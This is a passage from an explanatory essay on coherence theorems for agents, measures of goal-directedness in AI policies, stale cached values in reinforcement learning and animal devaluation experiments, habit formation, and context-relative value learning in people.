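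Suppose the values of 6 and 3 with one turn left must be equal, and that on the last turn the policy moves from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 10. Since the policy is optimal, the value of 6 is the utility of finishing on 8, and the value of 3 is the utility of finishing on 10, so the player must be indifferent between finishing on 8 and on 10. If other choices imply that 10 and 15 have equal utility, then 8 must have that utility too. If such equalities connect all 100 final numbers, the only utility function that fits the policy is the trivial one, which assigns every number the same utility.

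The proof also works in the other direction. Suppose the forced equalities leave the final states in two or more separate groups. The policy's choices between groups cannot form a loop, because a loop would force those groups to be equal and merge them. The groups can therefore be ranked so that the policy always chooses the highest one available. Assigning higher numbers to higher-ranked groups gives a utility function for which the policy is optimal.

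The theorem rules out, for example, a policy of never moving. If the agent could reach any state from any other, staying put would be optimal everywhere only if every state were equally good. This example involves no dealer or trades, so the theorem avoids the common objection to money pumps that nobody will actually exploit the agent. The theorem also extends to approximately optimal policies. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible result, contradictory choices between two states show that their values differ by at most ε, not that they are equal.

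However, the theorem sets a very low standard. A policy in the number game could treat 99 of the final numbers as equal and still pass, as long as it never gave up an available chance to reach the remaining number. Most mistakes a bounded agent makes by using a bad table would make its apparent goals coarser or stranger, but not trivial. According to the post, the result should survive some randomness in what happens next, but the proof fails if the agent cannot observe the whole state.

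### Objections

A common objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, which is true if the agent can receive rewards along the way. For any table of values for the number game, however badly corrupted, we can define the reward for moving from n to n′ on turn t as V(n, t) − V(n′, t + 1). The reward plus the value of the next number then always equals V(n, t), so every check passes. A policy is just as easy to justify. An agent that receives a large enough reward every time it swaps food is right to go round the cookie loop for ever.

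*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* replies that coherence concerns utility over something in particular, in this case the final state. The theorem shows that certain policies cannot result from caring only about that state. This answers the objection, but it also means that an observer must know what the agent cares about before calling it incoherent. A comment on Wentworth's earlier post gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act with honour and integrity at all times. Bob may turn down the quickest way out of debt without being confused.

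An observer who knows the rewards along the way can still check stored values against each other. The manager in the engine problem earns or pays something in every period, and the values of 5.34 and 4.31 satisfy the Bellman equation for those amounts, while wrong values would not. The checks are uninformative only when the observer can invent rewards to fit the values.

Another objection concerns environments shaped like a tree, where the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths meet. Each final state can be reached in only one way, so any path the agent takes is the best way to reach the state where it ends. The number game would be like this if the state included the full list of operations so far. It would have 1,048,576 final states, and no two starting points would offer a choice between the same pair of states, so no policy could contradict itself. These are also the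 environments where dynamic programming saves no work.

This matters because a complete description of the real world might well record every trace of the past, in which case no two histories would lead to the same state. Real agents observe the world in less detail and treat many different situations as the same, which makes paths meet again. But the theorem doesn't cover agents that see only part of the state, so this defence works only if the theorem can be extended to them, which nobody has yet shown.

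A third criticism comes from philosophers and concerns incomplete preferences. They argue that no theorem shows that an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility, although writers on AI risk have often claimed that "coherence theorems" show this. A strategy is dominated if another one is better for the agent in some respect and worse in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with their axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments could connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but they need further assumptions about how the agent will act.

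Completeness looks like the weakest of those assumptions. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it to the album. But she may still have no preference between the album and the egg with a dollar, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. Her preferences are then incomplete, and a single number for each item cannot represent them.

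A dealer might try to exploit the gap by offering her the album in exchange for the egg and a dollar, and then the egg alone in exchange for the album. She has no preference either way at each step, so she might accept both offers and end up a dollar poorer. She can protect herself by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. This rule never requires her to act against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own responses to them. But she has to remember past offers, which uses some of a bounded agent's limited memory.

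Her choices can still fail the test in the toy theorem. Suppose she keeps the egg when offered the album, keeps the album when offered the egg with a dollar, and accepts the dollar when she has the egg. A utility function that fit these choices would have to give the egg, the album, and the egg with a dollar the same value, even though she always takes the dollar. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* correctly argues that the theorem applies to an agent's choices whatever kind of preferences produce them. But failing the test shows only that no utility function over the three outcomes explains her choices, not that she has lost anything she wanted.

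### Measuring the coherence of a policy

The theorem sorts policies into those that fit some nontrivial utility function and those that do not. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead proposes a measure of how goal-directed a policy is, based on two ways of generating policies. Uniform policy sampling picks a random action for each state. Uniform reward sampling assigns a random reward to every transition between states, then finds a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards. A policy's score is its probability under uniform reward sampling divided by its probability under uniform policy sampling.

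This is another response to the objection about immediate rewards. Every policy is optimal for some set of rewards, but some are optimal for many more sets than others and get higher scores. Xu and Rivera also used a version in which only some transitions have rewards, because they considered a goal with fewer parts simpler.

Even a small environment with ten states and four actions has over a million policies, too many to work out in practice how many reward functions favour each one. Xu and Rivera instead trained a classifier to predict which method had produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier gives a 75% chance that a policy came from rewards, the policy's score is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

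They generated 10,000 environments of this size in which the agent could always stay where it was, then computed optimal policies for half and used random policies for the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy stayed in the same state. High-scoring policies did so less often and tended to keep more states within reach. A simple logistic classifier did about as well as a neural network.

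These results depend on the choice of rewards. With random rewards spread over the environment, an agent usually benefits from moving to a better place, so an agent whose goal was to stay where it started could pursue that goal perfectly and still score low.

A related experiment in 2024 used Taxi, a simple game in which a program learns to pick up and deliver passengers. Changing 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops lowered their coherence scores, as expected. But scores also started to fall after about 10,000 episodes of training. The classifier that produced the scores had learned from policies with only 1,000 episodes of training, so it may have responded to features of that training as well as to coherence.

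Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in each answer, some from ten random tokens, and some from only one. A classifier using the models' internal activations could place the three kinds in the right order, even for models trained on a different set of problems. This tested whether training leaves a recognisable mark, not whether the models' choices were consistent.

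Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, define incoherence in terms of an agent's ability to anticipate its own actions. They consider a model that has learned to predict behaviour. Someone then uses it as an agent by asking which action would probably come next if the outcome were a success. In their example, a runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path later forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both branches give a 3/4 chance of success.

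The model's first estimates are for runners who choose at random at every fork. Such runners have a 1/2 chance of success on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest, so the model chooses the ridge only 40% of the time. But when the model reaches the fork on the ridge, it always takes the safe branch, because only that branch leads to success. It is therefore certain to succeed whenever it chooses the ridge. The estimate of 1/2 was right for a runner who chose at random, so making it more accurate for such runners would not help.

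Training the model on its own actions helps. In the mountain race, one more round raises the chance of choosing the ridge to about 47%, and another raises it to 54%. Karwowski and Douglas proved that repeated rounds never reduce the expected return. They also showed that the policy approaches an optimal one if the original model gave every action some chance.

Karwowski and Douglas measure incoherence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's policy and the policy that its own future returns would recommend. A score of zero does not imply that the policy is optimal. In 140 small random environments, however, return and coherence rose together over four rounds of retraining, with an average correlation of 0.978 within each environment. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities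 that both improve over a few rounds will be highly correlated. Across all environments and rounds together, the correlation was 0.863. Karwowski and Douglas have not yet tested the measure on large trained models.

Other recent work compares an agent's behaviour with a goal that the researchers have chosen. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places a language model in grids 7 to 15 squares across, ranging from open spaces to mazes, and compares its moves with the shortest route to a target. The researchers stop each attempt at one and a half times the length of the shortest route because the model sometimes gets stuck moving back and forth between squares. Comparing moves with the shortest route can detect inefficiency that a coherence test would allow, but it requires knowing the goal in advance.

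Researchers have also tested whether language models choose consistently between pairs of options. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses choices between real-world tasks, and cites another 2026 study that found the models' choices only moderately coherent. Pairwise tests can detect a loop like the one among the cookie, the carrot and the pizza, but they do not check whether values satisfy the Bellman equation, because they do not follow the model through a sequence of states.

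## Stored values that are out of date

The number game has fixed rules and scores, so a correct entry in its table stays correct. Most things that people and animals value are less stable. Shops raise their prices, and someone who loved a dish last year may be sick of it now. A stale value was right when the agent computed it but is wrong now because the world or the agent's goals have changed. An agent with stale values can choose badly, and sometimes inconsistently, even if it never miscalculated.

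### A cycle made of correct comparisons

Suppose an agent chooses between three cafés, A, B and C, and stores the result each time it compares two of them. On day 1, A is worth 5, B is worth 4 and C is worth 3. The agent compares A with B and stores "A over B". That night A's cook leaves, and A's value drops to 2. On day 2, the agent compares B with C and stores "B over C", then compares C with A and stores "C over A". Each stored result was correct when the agent made the comparison, but together they form a cycle that a dealer could exploit, as with the commuter's saved judgments about the bus, bicycle and car.

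Only "A over B" is out of date. Changing it to "B over A" would restore the correct order for day 2, which is B, C, A. But the agent can't tell from the cycle alone which entry is out of date. To find out, it would need to have stored the date of each comparison, or it would have to compare the cafés again.

Updating only some of the stored comparisons can turn a consistent order into a cycle. Suppose the agent had made all three comparisons on day 1 and stored the order A, B, C. On day 2 it has time to repeat one. If it compares A with B again, it ends up with the order B, A, C, which is partly wrong but consistent. If it compares A with C instead, it creates the cycle. With more options, a partial update is very unlikely to avoid a cycle. If the best of 20 cafés becomes the worst, 19 stored comparisons are out of date. There are 92,378 ways to choose ten of them to correct, and the only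 choice that avoids a cycle is the comparisons with the ten best of the other cafés.

An agent that stores one number for each café avoids this problem. If it misses the change on day 2, it still has 5, 4 and 3 in its table and goes to A when B would be better. That is a mistake, but the ranking has no cycle. When the agent finds out about the cook, it changes one number, which updates all of A's comparisons. The table is also smaller, since 20 cafés need 20 numbers instead of an entry for each of 190 pairs. But the agent has to put a number on each café, which can be harder than noticing that one lunch was better than another.

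A table of numbers rules out cycles only while the numbers stay the same. An agent whose numbers were always up to date would choose A over B on day 1, then B over C and C over A on day 2. The agent with stored comparisons made the same three choices, so an observer who ignored the dates would see a cycle in both agents. Offering A and B again on day 2 would distinguish them, because the agent with current numbers would take B and the one with the old comparison would take A.

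### How a change spreads through a chain

Agents compute most of their stored values from other stored values, so one change can make many of them out of date. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) analyses a simple case from animal psychology. A hungry rat presses a lever, which drops a food pellet into a tray, and then puts its head into the tray to get the pellet. If the pellet is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the correct Q-value is 1 for both pressing the lever and going to the tray.

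Suppose the rat eats some of these pellets in its home cage, becomes ill and will no longer touch them. The pellet is now worth 0. But nothing that happened in the cage involved the lever or the tray, so both Q-values are still 1. A rat that acted on them would press the lever, go to the tray and refuse the pellet.

A local check, which compares each stored value with the value of the next step, would find only one of the two errors. The entry for going to the tray is 1 but the pellet is worth 0, so the check catches that error. The entry for pressing the lever matches the entry for going to the tray, since both are 1, so it passes even though it is just as wrong.

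If the lever keeps delivering pellets, Q-learning corrects the values one step at a time, starting nearest the food. With a learning rate of 0.5, they change as follows:

| Presses since the illness | Value of pressing the lever | Value of going to the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.06 |

The first press did not change the lever's value, because the tray's stored value was still 1 when the rat pressed. Each extra step in the chain adds one more trial of delay, so in a chain of ten actions, the first action's value would not start to fall until the tenth trial.

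### Experiments with devalued food

Psychologists have used this situation to test whether animals act on stored values. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one of two foods, sugar pellets or grain pellets, and gave them the other free. They then took the lever away and made the rats ill when they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. This was the food they had worked for in the experimental group and the free food in the control group. Perez and Dickinson (2019) describe the procedure in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*.

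The experimenters then returned the lever but delivered no food, a procedure called extinction. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, any difference between the groups had to come from what the rats already knew.

The control group was necessary because illness might make a rat press less for other reasons, such as a general loss of appetite. Both groups had been ill and had the same history of pressing and being fed, so their cached values for the lever should have been the same. If the rats had relied on those values, both groups would have pressed equally often. Instead, the rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less. Adams and Dickinson found this in two experiments, one that provided the foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session. They also confirmed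 afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have known which food the lever produced and used that knowledge when deciding whether to press.

In 1982, Adams found instead that rats trained for much longer kept pressing a lever for a food they would no longer eat, as expected if they were relying on cached values. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when its outcome loses value, and habitual if it does not.

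Long training does not always have this effect. Daw and colleagues describe experiments in which rats could earn two foods, each with a different action. Even after long training, devaluing one food still reduced the action that earned it. Devaluation also still reduced visits to the tray when it no longer reduced lever pressing. The evidence for this second finding is weaker, because in the main experiment the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled the control group with two groups of brain-damaged rats.

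Rats that ignore devaluation eventually adjust to it. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, heavily trained rats fail to adjust only in tests where the experimenters withhold the food. We would expect this if the rats relied on a cached value, which can fall only when a rat presses the lever and receives the unwanted pellet.

### Planning and caching in one agent

Daw and colleagues explained these findings with a model in which two systems estimate the values of the same actions. The planning system learns which state follows each action and what each final outcome is worth. It evaluates the lever by working through the consequences afresh. Pressing the lever puts a pellet in the tray, going to the tray leads to eating the pellet, and the pellet is now worth nothing. The caching system looks up a single number for the lever, determined by past rewards. Researchers call planning "model-based"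 and caching "model-free" because only planning uses a model of what leads to what.

The planning system and the caching system both make errors, but for different reasons. A real brain cannot follow every branch of a large tree of possibilities, so the planning system has to approximate. The model represents this by adding some random error for each step the planning system looks ahead. Looking up a cached value adds no such error, but cached values learn more slowly from the same experience, because information about the food takes several trials to affect the lever's cached value. Both systems also give less weight to old experiences, since the task may have changed, so neither ever becomes completely certain.

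In the model, each system has a probability distribution for the value of each action. For each action, the agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance, which is the more certain one. If, after the illness, planning values pressing the lever at 0.1 with a variance of 0.02, and the cached value is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, the agent uses 0.9, and the rat will probably press the lever.

This rule can fail when a cached value is out of date. The variance that measures the cached estimate's uncertainty comes from past trials with the lever, so it does not increase when the animal becomes ill in its home cage, even though the illness makes the estimate badly wrong.

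Daw and colleagues simulated up to 100 rewarded trials. Early in training, planning gave more certain estimates than caching for every action, because planning can apply each new experience to all its estimates at once. After long training, the cached value became more certain for the lever, which is two steps from the food. Planning remained more certain for going to the tray, which takes one less step to evaluate. It also remained more certain for the lever when there were two actions and two foods, because each action then had fewer trials. The experiments with rats showed the same pattern.

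The model therefore shows how an animal can work for food it does not want. After long training, the cached value controls lever pressing and planning controls the trip to the tray. When the food loses its value, the simulated rat keeps pressing but becomes less likely to collect the pellets. To an observer who explains both actions by how much the rat values the pellets, it seems to want them at the lever but not at the tray. Yet both systems have the same goal, which Daw and colleagues contrast with theories in economics in which an impulsive part of the brain interferes with a rational one.

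Studies of brain damage support the idea of two systems. When experimenters damage a rat's dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region associated with habits, the rat remains sensitive to devaluation even after long training. When they damage part of the prefrontal cortex instead, the rat ignores devaluation even after moderate training. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) found that disrupting a region of the right prefrontal cortex made people rely more on cached values. Disrupting the same region on the left impaired planning only in people with low working memory.

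Daw and colleagues kept the two systems separate for simplicity, but they expected real brains to combine them, much as Samuel's checkers program searched a few moves ahead and then used a stored result. Such a plan can be sound at every step and still go wrong because the stored value at the end is out of date. There is some evidence for this in animals, which can learn a new action to obtain a signal for food even after the food has lost its value. The signal apparently has its own cached value, and the new action takes on that value.

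Whether rats become habitual depends on more than the amount of training. Experiments from 1974, 1975 and 1980 had found no effect of devaluation. Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference between these results and Adams and Dickinson's to how the food was delivered. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food. The earlier experiments used interval schedules, in which food becomes available only after some time has passed. In 1983, Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules while keeping the chance of food per press the same, and devaluation reduced pressing only in rats on the ratio schedule. They found the same difference when they matched the amount of food per minute.

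Perez and Dickinson argue that the correlation between how fast a rat presses and how much food it gets is what matters. On a ratio schedule, a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule that provides food every 30 seconds on average, the rat gets about two pellets a minute whether it presses 20 or 40 times a minute, so it has less evidence that pressing causes the food. This is a problem for theories in which the probability of reward determines how an animal evaluates an action, because that probability was the same on both schedules. If they are right, a rat might also ignore devaluation because it never learned what the lever does, and so can't use planning to correct the lever's stale value.

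### Storing where actions lead

A cached value for the lever combines where pressing leads with how much the result is worth. An agent could instead store the two separately, so that a change in one would not make its record of the other out of date. Peter Dayan proposed a way to do this, the successor representation. For every pair of states, the agent stores how often it expects to visit the second after starting from the first, with later visits discounted. To value a starting state, the agent multiplies the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adds up the results, as *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* explains.

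In matrix form, the values are

V = MR

where R lists the current reward in each state and M contains the expected visits. *Reward Bases* derives this from the usual definition of value. If T contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's current policy, then

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R

The part in brackets is M, and I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit to the starting state. The agent can learn M from experience much as it learns cached values, by updating the entries for each state it leaves.

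Suppose a building has two separate corridors, one through rooms A1, A2 and A3 and the other through B1, B2 and B3. A3 contains a reward of 10, B3 a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting from A1, the discounted number of visits is 1 for A1, 0.9 for A2, 0.81 for A3 and 0 for the B rooms. A1 is therefore worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, and B1 is worth 0.81 × 1 = 0.81.

If someone swaps the two rewards, the agent only needs to see A3 and B3 to update R. The stored visits are still correct, so A1's value immediately falls to 0.81 and B1's rises to 8.1. An agent with ordinary cached values would need to walk the corridors again.

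Suppose instead that someone moves the doors, so that A2 leads to B3 and B2 leads to A3. The agent discovers this by starting from A2 and B2. It updates the expected visits from those rooms, which makes A2 worth 0.9 and B2 worth 9. But it has not been back to A1 or B1, so their entries still describe the old corridors. The agent would choose A1 over B1 at the entrance, but B2 over A2 if it started one room further on.

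The table gives the values three agents would assign to A1 and B1 after each change if they had seen only the later rooms. The planning agent's values are correct.

| What the agent uses | Rewards swapped | Doors moved |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | A1 = 8.1, B1 = 0.81 | A1 = 8.1, B1 = 0.81 |
| Successor representation | A1 = 0.81, B1 = 8.1 | A1 = 8.1, B1 = 0.81 |
| Planning | A1 = 0.81, B1 = 8.1 | A1 = 0.81, B1 = 8.1 |

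*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment with the same structure. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each sequence leading to a different reward. Next, they see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final pictures swapped. They then say which starting picture they prefer. Either change should reverse their preference, so people who plan should do equally well in both conditions.

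According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found in 2017 that people have difficulty adjusting when the route changes. They called this a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". Because people had difficulty rather than failing completely, as in the table, the result would also fit a mixture of stored visits and some planning.

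Even when only the rewards change, the successor representation can give the wrong value, because the stored visits depend on the agent's old policy. Suppose a corridor ends in a fork, with a reward of 10 in the left room and nothing in the right room, and the agent always goes left. The corridor is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If a reward of 20 appears in the right room, the corridor is worth 18 to an agent that goes right. But the agent has stored no visits to that room, so it still values the corridor at 9 and would choose an alternative worth 12 instead. If someone put the agent at the fork, it would go right for the 20.

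Storing expected visits also takes more memory. A building with 100 rooms needs 100 cached values, but M has 10,000 entries.

Experiments with rats help separate these methods. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* sets out how an agent using each one should respond when an outcome loses its value. An agent that plans should adjust immediately, and so should one that uses the successor representation, as long as it has practised the sequence well and the sequence hasn't changed recently. An agent with cached values should adjust only after experiencing the devalued outcome. A heavily trained rat has practised the route from lever to food hundreds of times, so if it used the successor representation, it should stop pressing. The rats that kept pressing in 1982 fit cached values better.

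### Failures to produce habits in people

Until 2018, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more. Those with three days of training went on pressing for that snack more than those with one day. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to produce the same effect, two of them close replications of Tricomi's experiment:

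| Outcome | Participants | Amount of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| Winning coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 key presses |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 key presses |

None of the experiments succeeded. In the first, participants learned to press a foot pedal whenever a signal warned of a shock to one of their wrists. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist. Someone who relied on a stored value would have kept pressing the pedal in response to that wrist's signal. On average, participants responded 74% less to the signal for the disconnected wrist and only 2% less to the other signal. Those with more training adjusted about as well as those with less.

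The experiment with noises came closest to finding an effect, but the people with the most training did no worse than those with the least. In the other three, the data were roughly four times as likely if the length of training made no difference to how well people adjusted as if it did. The researchers in Amsterdam added a fast test, in which participants had less than a second to respond to each picture and were supposed to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other.

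de Wit and colleagues discuss several possible explanations. The training may have been too short, since one study in which people kept diaries found that a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range from 18 to 254. People may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them, in which case a test would need to distract them or put them under stress. Tricomi's participants were lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have had that effect. They also received one of the instructions less often. In the replications, the experimenters reminded people every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more of a snack.

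A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did find an effect of longer training, using a game on people's phones instead of a laboratory experiment. Participants with more training were less sensitive to devaluation, as in rats. But the people who engaged most with the game were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards, so repetition alone can't explain the difference.

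A person who fails a devaluation test may go on responding because the cached value is strong or because planning is weak. De Wit and colleagues point out that this affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients adjust less well to devaluation than other people, and researchers had taken this as a sign of excessive habits. If training doesn't strengthen habits in these tasks, weak planning is a better explanation.

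Other studies have used a game in which planning and cached values lead to different choices to measure how much people rely on each. In two studies that de Wit and colleagues cite, people who planned more also adjusted better after devaluation, but how much people relied on cached values was unrelated to how well they adjusted. In an exploratory analysis, the phone study found that learning cached values was associated with goal-directed behaviour. If habits were simply cached values, people who relied on them more should have found it harder to adjust.

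### Habits without stored values

One response to this evidence is that habits may not involve values at all, as Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed in 2019. On their account, repeating an action in a situation strengthens the link between the two, whether or not the action brings a reward.

A habit can strengthen through repetition alone, whereas a Q-value depends on reward. In a simple model, each action has a habit strength that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 each time the agent performs the action. The strength is 0.65 after 10 repetitions and above 0.99 after 50, whether the reward is 1, 10 or nothing. The Q-value for a reward of 10 would be ten times as high as for a reward of 1, and it would fall if the reward disappeared.

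*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the competing view, in which a habit is a link between an action and its cached value. Like older theories of habit, this view holds that people respond based on past rewards and neglect their current goals.

Both accounts predict that a heavily trained rat will press for food it no longer wants, but they differ on what is out of date. If the rat has a cached value, that value is stale, and one could in principle find the error by comparing it with the worth of the food. If the rat has only a habit strength, it has stored part of a policy without the reasons for it, so there is no estimate to check. The accounts also differ on what happens when the rat repeats the mistake, since each disappointing outcome lowers a cached value while each repetition increases a habit strength.

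The finding that trained rats adjust when the food is present does not decide between the two accounts. It might seem to favour cached values, but *Hierarchical Action Control* treats it as evidence that goal-directed control can suppress a habit. On that reading, the habit may still be as strong as before.

Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested how repetition affects habits. They fixed their design and predictions in a registered report, and varied how often people performed a response independently of how much it was worth. The more often participants had made a choice during training, the stronger their habit was in the later test. This kind of habit had little relation to measures of habit based on value. People may therefore have both kinds, and what looks like a single tendency to act on old information may have several causes.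 Someone who still drives to a shop that has become expensive may have an outdated estimate of its prices, which seeing the new prices could correct. But if repetition produced the habit, knowing the new prices would not weaken it, and the driver would have to practise going somewhere else.

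## Values stored relative to the options they were learned with

A stored value can mislead an agent even if nothing has changed since the agent learned it. Suppose two teachers grade on a curve, so the best pupil in each class gets an A. Each teacher's grades rank that teacher's own pupils correctly, but they don't show how strong the class is. A school that used the grades to compare pupils across classes might therefore choose the best pupil in a weak class over an average pupil in a strong class, even if the average pupil knows much more. When people learn the values of options by trial and error, they seem to store some of what they learn in a similar way, relative to the other options they were learning about.

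### How the scale gets lost

For a choice with no later consequences, the Q-learning rule reduces to

Q ← Q + α × (r − Q)

With enough experience and a small learning rate α, Q ends up close to the option's average reward. A relative learner follows the same rule but first converts the reward r into a number that depends on the context, meaning the group of options that usually appear together.

One such conversion is reference-point centring. The agent keeps an estimate V of the average reward in the context and learns from r − V, so a reward counts as good only if it is better than usual there. Another is range adaptation, in which the agent learns from

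(r − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the context. The worst outcome becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, whatever they were originally worth.

Suppose an agent learns about four buttons. Two of them always appear together and pay 10 points or nothing, one with a 75% chance of paying and the other with a 25% chance. The other two also appear together and have the same chances, but they pay 1 point or nothing. If the agent sees the results of both buttons in a pair equally often, its stored values approach these:

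| Button | Expected value | Stored value with centring | Stored value with range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 10 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0.25 |
| 75% chance of 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 25% chance of 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Now someone offers the agent a 25% chance of 10 points or a 75% chance of 1 point. With range adaptation, the stored values are 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent takes the chance of 1, which earns 0.75 points on average instead of 2.5. With centring, the stored values are −2.5 and 0.25, so it makes the same mistake. The methods differ when both options have the same probability. Centring correctly ranks a 75% chance of 10 above a 75% chance of 1, but it ranks a 25% chance of 10 below a 25% chance of 1. Range adaptation makes the agent indifferent in both cases, which is worse than centring for the 75% pair but better for the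 25% pair.

Both methods rank the buttons correctly within each pair, so the agent makes no mistakes as long as it only chooses between buttons in the same pair. Adding 7 to every entry for one turn of the number game was harmless for a similar reason. Psychologists reveal the problem with a transfer test. They teach people about options in separate contexts, then ask them to choose between options from different contexts.

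Because each button has one stored number, the agent's choices are a stable misranking and not a cycle.

The agent could avoid the error with little extra memory by storing the smallest reward and the range of rewards for each context. It could then convert 0.25 back into 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 whenever it needed to compare buttons from different pairs.

People make the same mistake as the agent. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment with these payoffs, in which 800 people each completed one of eight versions. In the transfer test, participants chose the 25% chance of 10 over the 75% chance of 1 only 42% of the time. They had learned the original pairs fairly well, choosing correctly 69% of the time. But 42% is not far below half, and people varied a lot, so most of them probably kept some information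 about the size of the rewards.

### Choosing a 60% chance over an 80% chance

Someone who usually eats in mediocre restaurants may order a familiar, middling wine over a better one, because the middling wine always stood out from the poor ones on the list while the better one came from a list of excellent wines. This example comes from Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017), in *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*. They proposed that people store how much better one option is than the other, and update this difference D after seeing what both options paid:

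D ← D + α × [(r_A − r_B) − D]

Participants chose between abstract symbols that paid a small fixed reward or nothing. In two experiments, with 30 and 24 people, symbol A paid 70% of the time and appeared with B, which paid 50% of the time. C paid 50% of the time and appeared with D, which paid 30%. After 30 trials with each pair, the experimenters switched without warning to A against C and B against D. Someone who had learned the actual chances would choose A and B. Someone who had learned only how each symbol compared with its partner would have no preference, because A and C were each better than their partners by 20 percentage points, and B and D were each worse by the same amount. On the first trial after the switch, people did no better than chance.

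Confusion about the sudden change could explain that result, so Klein and colleagues included a test in which relative learning should create a preference. Two symbols each paid 80% of the time, but one had appeared with a symbol that paid 20% of the time and the other with one that paid 60% of the time. People preferred the symbol that had been paired with the 20% one. In a third experiment, with 21 people, the pairs were 60% against 10% and 80% against 70%, so the better symbols had relative values of 0.5 and 0.1. When offered these two symbols together, people tended to choose the 60% one over the 80% one.

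This is a wrong ordering of two options. It is not a context reversal, because nobody had chosen between the same two symbols in another setting, nor is it a cycle, which would require comparisons among at least three options. Participants continued to see the results of their choices, and in the first two experiments they corrected the ordering within several trials, learning to favour the symbol that paid more often. A slight preference between the two 80% symbols lasted longer, perhaps because it didn't reduce their expected reward.

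Range adaptation as described above cannot explain these results. The possible outcomes in every pair were the same reward or nothing, so rescaling by the range would still have ranked an 80% chance of reward above a 60% chance. The results require something closer to centring, in which an option's value depends on how good its partner was.

The second experiment used brain scanning. Activity in the striatum increased when the chosen symbol paid and decreased when the rejected one would have paid. It was also lower when people expected their choice to beat the alternative. A signal for updating the difference between two options should behave this way, though the effect of the chosen symbol's expected value did not survive a statistical correction, so the evidence for that component was weaker. Klein and colleagues found no brain region with the signal needed to update each option's value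 separately, but they note that scanning could miss a brief one.

### Small wins and avoided losses

Klein and colleagues varied only the chance of a reward. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) also varied the size of the payoff and whether people stood to win or lose. They taught 60 people about four pairs of symbols. With two of the pairs, people could win either €1 or 10 cents, and with the other two they could lose either €1 or 10 cents. Within each pair, one symbol had a 75% chance of the payoff and the other had a 25% chance. Participants saw each pair 20 times in a session. After the second session, they chose between all 28 possible pairs of that session's eight symbols, four times each, without seeing any results.

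Bavard and colleagues combined centring and range adaptation in one formula:

r_rel = r / |V| + max(0, −V / |V|)

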